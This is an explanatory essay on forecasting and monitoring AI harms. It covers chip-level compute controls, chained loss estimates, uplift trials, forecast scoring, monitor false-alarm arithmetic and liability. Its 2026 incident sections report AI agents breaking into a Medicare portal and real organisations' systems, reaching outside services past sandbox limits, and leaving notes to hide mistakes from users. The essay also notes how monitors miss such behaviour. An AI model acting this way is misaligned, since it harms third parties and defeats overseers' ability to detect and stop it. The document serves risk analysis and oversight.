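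In a design called flexHEG, a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure. It monitors all data and instructions that go in or out, and can block work that breaks its rules. It might stop a training run above a certain size unless the owner has a licence, or allow a model to run only on approved chips with the model's safeguards in place. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second processor would need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the AI chip if an update was missed. Either the owner alone or a group of states could set the rules.

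A limit applied to each chip separately would be easy to evade, because a company could spread one large training run over thousands of chips. The chips would therefore have to exchange signed messages and add up their work. Even with a correct total, the rule would limit only the amount of computing. If training methods improve, a run below the limit could produce a more dangerous model than expected when the limit was set.

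Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is technically feasible, but expect that very strong physical security and sophisticated rules could take several years to develop. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras, and on security features that chip makers are already developing for other reasons. The design would not restrict chips made without it, so a state with its own chip factories could leave an agreement by producing new chips without it.

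A flexHEG chip also can't determine how people will use its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so a rule on the chip would have to allow both or block both.

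## How well can future harms be forecast?

Forecasts of harm are usually much less reliable than forecasts of what a model will do, because harm also depends on how people use the model and respond to it. Forecasters can check and improve their estimates of common events that happen within a year or two. If they disagree about the chance of an unprecedented disaster, even by a factor of ten, what happens will probably not show who was closer.

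### From behaviour to harm

Suppose tests suggest that the purchasing agent will accept 10 percent of the false invoices it receives. This is a forecast of behaviour. Forecasting the company's losses also requires estimates of how many false invoices will arrive, how many payments will get past the gateway, and how much money the bank can recover. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly separates what a model can do from who might misuse it and under what conditions.

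The company can write its estimate as a chain:

expected yearly loss = N × P(accepted) × P(released | accepted) × P(not recovered | released) × L

N is the number of false invoices a year, L is the average loss per successful one, and the vertical bar means "given that". With 1,000 false invoices, probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and an average loss of $3,000, the expected loss is $18,000 a year.

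*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same structure to cyber and biological attacks. It notes that multiplying the probabilities of the stages is exact only when each one assumes that all earlier stages succeeded. For example, the gateway may stop 80 percent of all false invoices but far fewer of those good enough to fool the agent. If the company then uses the overall figure, it will underestimate its losses.

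When estimates are multiplied, their errors multiply too. Suppose each of the five numbers could be three times too high or too low. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so the loss could be anywhere from $74 to $4.4 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a comparable range is $1,500 to $210,000, a factor of about 12 either way. But errors are often related, for example when one expert misjudges fraudsters' skill and uses that judgement for every link.

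A chain with fixed numbers also doesn't account for how the links change as fraudsters adapt and companies tighten their checks after losing money.

### A model of ransomware losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) develops nine chains of this kind for cyberattacks in which criminals or states might use AI. One concerns gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The model starts with estimates for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

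| Input | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 10 | 1 to 40 | About 700 ransomware groups, reduced by a series of assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | A judgement based on three estimates: 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given only for individual steps | Chances of each step multiplied together, such as 90% for collecting the data and 80% for the final encryption |
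| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | A mean payment of $550,000, made by 30% of victims |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | A survey of companies |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a loss of about $102 million a year. Some of the inputs are little more than guesses. To estimate the number of gangs, for instance, Murray and colleagues assume that 40 percent both steal and encrypt data, although they also cite reports of data theft in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware cases. Those reports don't show how many of the thieves also encrypted data, but if the share were 90 percent, the estimated loss would more than double.

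They could make one rough check. Scaled up to all ransomware groups, their figures imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, and one company counted $813 million in actual payments in 2024. This gives some support to the ransom estimates, which make up a fifth of the modelled loss, but it does not test the estimates of what AI adds.

Murray and colleagues asked experts how each model input would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts gave estimates for the ransomware model. For all nine models, the team also used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as five different specialists. A program then drew a value for each input from the experts' ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times.

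With the best AI of autumn 2025, the simulated experts' estimates put the yearly loss between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, with a most likely value of $103 million. That value is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so its closeness to the $102 million above does not mean that AI adds nothing to the loss. With an AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, which largely overlaps the first. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some comparisons more than ten times as large, so the result may depend as much on which experts are asked as on how capable the AI is.

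The model assumes attackers have full use of the AI system and leaves out new defences companies might adopt. Murray and colleagues say readers should not treat the results as a forecast or base decisions on the exact numbers.

### What a capability score leaves out

Murray and colleagues had to rely on judgement because no data connect a benchmark score to success in a real attack. In biology, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured one such connection directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Leading models were already beating experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, and the study tested whether the models would help beginners do the work.

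In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI changing a beginner's chance of success by anything from a cut of three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

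Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Analysing all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

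The participants' records suggest why good test scores did not lead to more success. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In cell culture, the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did no better.

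The trial covers only some of the steps between having a model and carrying out an attack. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial also did not test newer models, or AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that a test score can overstate how much a model helps in practice, but weak evidence about how much the models of late 2026 would help.

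A large effect in the laboratory need not mean an equally large effect on harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

### How to score a forecast

One outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. If a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, the event may still have been unlikely. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

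Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two qualities that the score rewards. Calibration means that events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

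Suppose ten of a company's 100 suppliers go bankrupt in a year. Anna gave every supplier a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy, so her Brier score is 0.09 (lower is better). Ben gave 20 suppliers a 40 percent chance, and eight of them failed. He gave the other 80 a 2.5 percent chance, and two failed. His score is 0.0675. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help the company choose its suppliers.

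Scoring forecasts also requires establishing what happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about real events and determine the answers several months later. It estimates that about 95 percent of the answers were correct, which would leave about 75 wrong. On these questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. Such scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, because easier questions produce better scores.

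### How forecasters have done

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Some were experts on those risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

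According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same error in forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. On the mathematics benchmark, AI systems reached high scores that forecasters had considered very unlikely.

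Forecasts of the laboratory trial were wrong in the opposite direction. Experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Much of the error came from underestimating how hard the tasks were, with or without AI. The superforecasters came closer than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. The forecasts also implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. That figure is within the trial's confidence interval, so the trial has not refuted this part of the prediction.

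These records suggest that forecasters underestimated how well AI models would do on written tests and overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory. Raising or lowering every forecast of AI risk would not correct both errors, because forecasting how an AI system's behaviour could lead to harm involves both kinds of estimate.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on the institute's ongoing forecasting test. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cautions that most of the questions resolved so far looked only a short time ahead. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but the limitation is real. The review of forecasting recommends regular tournaments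 on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Combined forecasts can be much more accurate when they give more weight to people with good records, but according to the review, how to extend this to distant events is an open problem.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose one forecaster gives a certain disaster a 1 percent chance each year, and another gives it 0.1 percent. Ten years pass without the disaster. The probability of this was

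0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4 percent for the forecaster who said 1 percent

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0 percent for the forecaster who said 0.1 percent

Both forecasts made a quiet decade likely, so the record does little to show which is right. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the lower forecast a 52 percent chance. It would take about 330 quiet years to make the odds 20 to 1 in its favour. A single year with a disaster would shift the odds tenfold towards the higher forecast, but only after the harm had happened.

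If one forecaster puts the chance of a global disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years without a disaster won't show which is right. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of their forecasts, would be 0.0001 and 0.000001, both nearly perfect. An insurer could settle the same disagreement about warehouse fires by watching 1,000 similar warehouses for a year and seeing whether about ten burned or about one. There is no such group of comparable cases for a global disaster.

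Weather forecasters have a milder version of this problem. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that scientists have tested AI weather models over a few years at most, which is short compared with many atmospheric processes. They add that some extremes, such as tropical cyclones, are rare in any one place but more frequent across the globe. Meteorologists can therefore collect cases from many regions.

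Forecasts of AI-enabled disasters often involve probabilities this small. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain levels of ability. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be 97 percent at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher one. Even this estimated fivefold increase in risk would therefore be very hard to check against events.

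### Should anyone put a number on it?

Critics of numerical forecasts worry that a figure such as 1.5 percent makes an opinion look like a measurement. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) considers how an AI model for biology might make an attack easier. To avoid suggesting more objectivity than the evidence allows, it rates each step "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely". The evidence behind such ratings has often been weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods.

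Verbal estimates avoid false precision, but forecasters can't multiply them along a chain of events. They can also hide large disagreements, since both forecasters in the ten-year example could call the disaster "unlikely". Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, and that the nuclear and aviation industries moved from words to numbers over time. Their model supports this argument, because readers can see the 40 percent assumption about ransomware gangs and work out how a different figure would change the result.

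The strongest reason for forecasting harms in numbers is that decisions depend on them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $5 million a year and is well worth buying. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it prevents an expected loss of $500,000 a year, which is less than it costs. People who refuse to estimate the risk must still decide whether to buy the safeguard, and on expected cost alone, not buying it makes sense only if the risk is below the break-even point of 0.2 percent.

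A rough range is enough for this decision if all of it lies on one side of 0.2 percent. The two forecasters' estimates in the example fall on opposite sides, and ten more quiet years will do little to settle their disagreement. They would do better to compare their estimates for each link in the chain, because a larger laboratory trial or a better count of attempted attacks could still change one of their minds.

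## What can monitoring do about failures that nobody ruled out?

Monitoring can shorten the time a failure continues, but it cannot rule out a failure in advance. It repeatedly verifies the recent past. For example, a program might check every hour that the purchasing agent made no unapproved payment in the previous hour. No check covers the next hour, but if the agent starts making unapproved payments at noon, the company can know by one o'clock instead of finding out at the annual audit.

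### From a signal to a correction

Monitoring helps little unless someone acts on the results, so it works as a loop. The company collects signals, such as the gateway's log, the bank's statement and complaints from suppliers. A detector, which may be a simple rule or another AI model, searches them and raises an alarm when, for example, the agent sends an established supplier's payment to a new account. An employee investigates by phoning the supplier. If the supplier knows nothing about the new account, the company intervenes by suspending the agent and asking the bank to hold the payment. It then corrects the fault, perhaps by making the gateway refuse new account numbers until a person confirms them.

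The company should also update its earlier estimate of the risk. Two errors on 5,000 sample invoices had put the upper limit at about 0.13 percent. Suppose monitoring finds 40 misdirected payments among the first 20,000, which is 0.2 percent. If the detector catches only 80 percent of misdirected payments, the best estimate of the total is 50, or 0.25 percent. Real invoices are evidently harder than the sample, and the company should redo any loss forecast based on the old figure.

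Some signals come from outsiders. In September 2026, Fortune reported that independent researchers had found traces of OpenAI's agents on more websites than previously known. On a small chemistry wiki set up by a schoolteacher, for example, agents made nearly 30 edits from May to July, sharing links that other agents could use in their work. A large company could easily miss so few edits among its training runs, but they stand out more on a small wiki.

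A rule about new account numbers catches only a failure that somebody has anticipated. To catch failures that nobody anticipated, the detector can flag anything unusual, such as a payment at three in the morning. This produces many more false alarms, because most unusual payments are harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one action in a million is harmful. The detector catches 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Over ten million actions, it can expect

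harmful actions caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms ≈ 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

The detector classifies 99.9 percent of all actions correctly, but only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If an employee needs five minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 830 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. Staying alert for the nine or ten real alarms is hard, because an employee who dismissed every alarm unread would almost always be right.

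Catching more of the harmful actions would barely change this. A detector that caught all ten would catch only 0.5 more on average. Wrongly flagging only 0.01 percent of harmless actions would leave the employee with 9,000 fewer false alarms to read. The company can also pass the alarms to a second, slower check. If that check keeps 95 percent of the real alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones, about 9 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, and a person can read them all in a day or so. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is doubtful if both are language models.

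### Fifty days or one hour

Detection delay is the time between a harmful event and its discovery by someone able to act. Suppose a fault in the agent causes 20 harmful actions a day:

found after 50 days: 20 × 50 = 1,000 harmful actions

found after one hour: 20 × 1/24 ≈ 0.8 harmful actions

To find the fault so early, the company needs a monitor that detects the fault itself, such as a changed setting in the gateway. A monitor that detects only harmful actions can't reveal the fault until one happens, which at this rate takes 72 minutes on average. If employees instead review a random 1 percent of payments, they will take about five days on average to find a harmful one, and by then the fault will have caused about 100.

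The calculation also assumes that the harm stops as soon as someone finds the fault. In practice, the time people take to respond matters as much as the time they take to notice the fault.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training an experimental model on research questions it was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

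| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gained access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
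| 19 September | The news had reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials | 92 |

OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face incident in July had led it to review earlier activity across billions of training and evaluation runs. The length of the detection delay depends on who had to act. OpenAI could restrict its models after 54 days, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it did not learn of the access for another month. OpenAI had written to a general inbox, which staff check once a day according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

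Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the late notice, but said the investigation would also examine why the government's own monitoring systems had missed the breach.

The early account of the incident was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length a later statement in which OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, but still reported no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. An organisation that receives an early notice should therefore treat it as the start of an investigation.

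OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access and its handling of the response. It has since replaced live internet access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages, and has added network restrictions and monitoring. According to the statement in IT-Online, the current monitoring would have detected the June activity and called on staff to review it urgently.

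OpenAI is still looking for earlier cases. It has told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, and expects its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of the Hugging Face incident also prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

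The models were doing exercises that required them to break into fictional targets. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment. In most of the runs, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months before anyone looked, and finding it then took about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

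False alarms are less of an obstacle in a review like this. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is far more common than one in a million. A detector with the error rates in the earlier example would have raised about 141 false alarms on these runs and probably caught five or six of the real cases. A small team could read all the alarms in a day.

Anthropic says it will extend its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them, and check outside suppliers more rigorously. It also repeated part of the exercise with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of one incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the model in the original incident, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated,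 so the test shows little about what they would do if they knew the target was real. The test is still a reasonable way to update a risk estimate, because the incident supplied a scenario that Anthropic's earlier tests had not been designed to cover.

### What developers watch for now

Anthropic monitors its publicly released models for misuse, partly with classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden. It switched these safeguards off for the tests to measure what the models could do without them, and says the safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI uses an AI grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, and it used these counts to score its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

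OpenAI also monitors models in training. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the new measures to an Australian parliamentary committee in October, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The system checks for attempts to reach the internet in ways the developers did not intend, and alerts staff who can pause or stop the run. Kwon said it had already helped them catch one more case.

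An incident on 20 September shows how a monitoring system can raise an alarm quickly and still fail to stop the agent. An agent in training reached a public chatbot outside its environment. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report. The agent received its first reply from outside at 9:50, the monitor raised its highest alarm 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand at 12:34. If the agent had been taking 20 harmful actions a day, it would have taken about 0.2 in the 12 minutes before the alarm and about 2.1 in the two and a half hours after it.

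OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitor had rated less severely than it should have. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that reviewers had misread some alarms. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they concluded that it had not got out, although its requests had reached outside services. OpenAI now blocks such access at two independent levels, either of which should be enough, and has revised its procedures for stopping a run. Axios reports that two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, staff had also seen an alarm about suspicious activity and decided that the test did not need to stop.

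OpenAI has started to publish some figures on what its monitors find. On 16 September, it released six reports of misbehaviour in training or testing, under a new policy that covers even incidents that caused no harm. In one, models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A monitor flagged the behaviour on 9 July, 40 days after the training run ended. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* reports that the behaviour appeared in 2.15 percent of the summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to carry its work forward, and in 0.27 percent of GPT-6 Astra's.

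The second rate is an eighth of the first, which is encouraging if the monitor works equally well on both models. If a monitor catches half as large a share of some behaviour in a new model as in the old one, the reported rate will halve even though the behaviour is just as common. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

A developer can estimate a monitor's catch rate by planting known examples of misbehaviour among real records and counting how many it finds. If it finds all of 300 planted examples, its miss rate for examples of that kind is probably below 1 percent, by the same arithmetic as for a run of clean tests. Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than planted examples, especially if the model tries to avoid notice. An agent may also exploit gaps in the monitoring, like those METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. OpenAI said in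 September that the industry had not solved monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Where monitoring comes too late or sees nothing

Monitoring limits harm only if people can respond before the harm becomes permanent. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a model published harmful software in a public registry. The registry's own security system removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. A detection delay of an hour looked excellent for a fault that does harm 20 times a day, but it was too long for software that other computers install automatically.

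For actions that are fast or impossible to undo, a company needs a barrier that acts beforehand, such as the payment gateway. The company can also slow the action down. If the bank holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, a monitor that takes an hour will finish well before the money moves, though honest suppliers will wait longer to be paid. A delay can't help once secret information has leaked, because the recipient already knows it.

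Developers cannot monitor some uses of their models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer receives no record of what the copy does and cannot suspend it. The same is true if someone steals the weights. Monitoring is then limited to the copy's effects at the banks, registries and other services it has to use. Victims may also report harm, but the 2026 cases suggest that they often fail to notice it. Neither Services Australia nor the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion before the developer told them.

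Other harms can't be seen in any single action. Suppose the purchasing agent has to choose between two equally good suppliers, and picks the larger one 52 percent of the time instead of 50. Each choice is defensible. An auditor needs at least about 2,500 such choices to tell a two-point difference from chance, because two standard errors, 2 × 0.5/√n, fall to 0.02 only when n reaches 2,500. A company that makes 300 such choices a year would need more than eight years. If 1,000 such companies use the same agent, together they make enough choices in three or four days, and small suppliers may be losing a lot of business. But each company sees only its own records, so someone would have to combine them.

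The AI provider may be able to do this if all the agents run on its servers. Even then, a monitor has to check for the right pattern. For example, one that only checks each payment for fraud will not raise an alarm about market share.

### The objection from privacy

Reading records puts users' privacy at risk, whether or not the records are combined. People ask AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies give them trade secrets. A provider that monitors all of this can misuse it, lose it to thieves, or have to hand it to a court or a government. Users who know that someone may be reading may also stop asking legitimate questions. False alarms make these problems worse. In the example with ten million actions, a human reviewer would look at about 10,000 harmless actions to find nine or ten harmful ones.

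Defenders of monitoring can reply that a program does most of the reading and a person sees only what it flags. A second automatic check can cut the number of harmless cases that reach a person from 10,000 to 100. The detector could also run inside secure hardware of the kind proposed for verifying computations, so that only alarms leave it. These measures reduce the intrusion considerably, but users must still trust whoever decides what the detector looks for, because a government could have the same system flag political dissent.

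Monitoring can also focus on actions instead of conversations. A monitor protecting the company's money needs to see the payment orders, but not every question employees ask the agent. This works less well for harms that consist of words, such as instructions for making a weapon.

The objection is weak when applied to monitoring a developer's own training and tests. The Medicare access and Anthropic's three incidents all happened during internal training or tests, on tasks the companies had set, so closer monitoring would not have required reading any customer's conversations.

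The hardest conflict is over how long to keep records. Deleting them quickly is one of the best protections for users, because nobody can steal or demand data that no longer exists. But both companies found their incidents by searching old records. If OpenAI had deleted its training records after 30 days, the record of the June access would have disappeared more than three weeks before the company documented it in August. A provider could keep detailed records of internal runs and of its agents' actions on other people's systems for a year or more, and delete ordinary conversations much sooner. Some misuse in those conversations would then stay undiscovered, because nobody knew what to look for until after the records were deleted.

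## How do risk management and law deal with the risk that remains?

Nobody can prove that the purchasing agent won't cause a serious loss next year, but the company must still decide whether to let it pay invoices. Risk management makes such decisions explicit. The company estimates what could go wrong, decides how much loss it can bear, adds safeguards, and names someone to accept the remaining risk. Laws on advanced AI require developers to document similar decisions and report serious failures, but mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

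### Setting a tolerance

The company first lists the hazards, such as accepting false invoices, paying the wrong account, or paying genuine invoices so early that no money is left for wages. It then estimates how likely and how costly each is. For false invoices, the chain of estimates gave an expected loss of $18,000 a year, with a plausible range of $1,500 to $210,000.

Next the owners set a risk tolerance, the amount of risk they will accept in return for the agent's benefits. They can't calculate this amount, because it depends on what they can afford and what they want. Suppose they accept an expected loss of up to $75,000 a year from false invoices, and a loss of up to $300,000 from any single fault. They need both limits because a company that can absorb small losses every year might not survive one large loss.

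The top of the range is above $75,000, so the company sets the gateway to refuse to pay for goods until the warehouse confirms delivery. If this safeguard stops two thirds of the losses, the expected loss falls to $6,000. With the same uncertainty as before, a factor of about 12 either way, the residual risk ranges from $500 to $72,000, which is just within the tolerance.

The finance director signs a record of the residual risk and of what would reopen the decision, such as a new model, a change to the gateway, or too many misdirected payments. If the agent misdirects one payment in 1,000, a quarter with 5,000 payments should contain about five errors. At that rate, eleven or more would occur by chance in about 1.4 percent of quarters, so eleven is a sensible trigger. The company should choose the number in advance, because managers who like the agent will otherwise find reasons to excuse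 the extra errors.

The director can accept a risk to the company's own money, but has no obvious right to accept one on behalf of a supplier whose bank details the agent might leak. This problem is much larger for AI developers, because many of the risks their managers accept fall on people outside the company.

### Spending caps, staged release and rollback

A spending cap limits the damage even if every forecast about the agent is wrong. Suppose the gateway stops all the company's payments once the day's total reaches $150,000. If employees always find a serious fault within two days, the agent can misdirect at most $300,000 before they stop it. This limit holds only if the gateway enforces the cap and the employees find the fault in time.

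The company can also extend the agent's authority in stages. A small first stage protects well against common failures but reveals little about rare ones. In the first three months, for example, the agent might handle 5 percent of invoices, or 250 payments. If it mishandles 2 percent of payments, this stage has a 99 percent chance of revealing the fault, and about five payments would go wrong instead of the 100 expected if it handled every invoice. If it mishandles one in 10,000, the chance of revealing the fault is only 2.5 percent.

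Rollback means returning to an earlier arrangement when something goes wrong. The company has to keep the previous version of the agent, and perhaps keep employing a clerk who still knows how to pay invoices. Rollback doesn't recover money that has already left the company.

AI developers use similar methods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which OpenAI first gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small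 group of trusted testers. The wider release was due within days, which left little time for slow or rare failures to appear.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

Insurance moves a loss to the insurer but doesn't by itself make the loss less likely. If a single fault could cost a company up to $300,000, a policy that covers the part above $50,000 reduces the company's worst case to $50,000 plus the premium. An insurer can also reduce the risk by requiring safeguards as a condition of cover.

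Insuring AI agents is difficult because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $250,000 loss. It can expect ten claims a year, costing $2.5 million. If the failures are independent, it will almost never receive more than 20 claims in a year. If every company uses the same model and a bad update affects them all, there will be no claims in most years, but about once a century the insurer will owe $250 million. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second.

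Liability law determines who must compensate others for harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or data loss from a defective product can claim without proving that the maker was negligent. Companies can't claim under it, so it would not help the purchasing company recover its money.

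Having to pay compensation gives a developer a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that some expected interference with other people's systems would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did. He does not extend this to unlimited damage. He also quotes Sean Heelan's objection that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead with as few incidents as possible, while outsiders expect a guarantee that training won't interfere with them at all. Better estimates of the risk won't settle this disagreement, because it is about who may decide how much risk is acceptable.

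Courts can also stop an activity before it causes more harm. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails that a third party has approved.

### How a safety case joins facts to predictions

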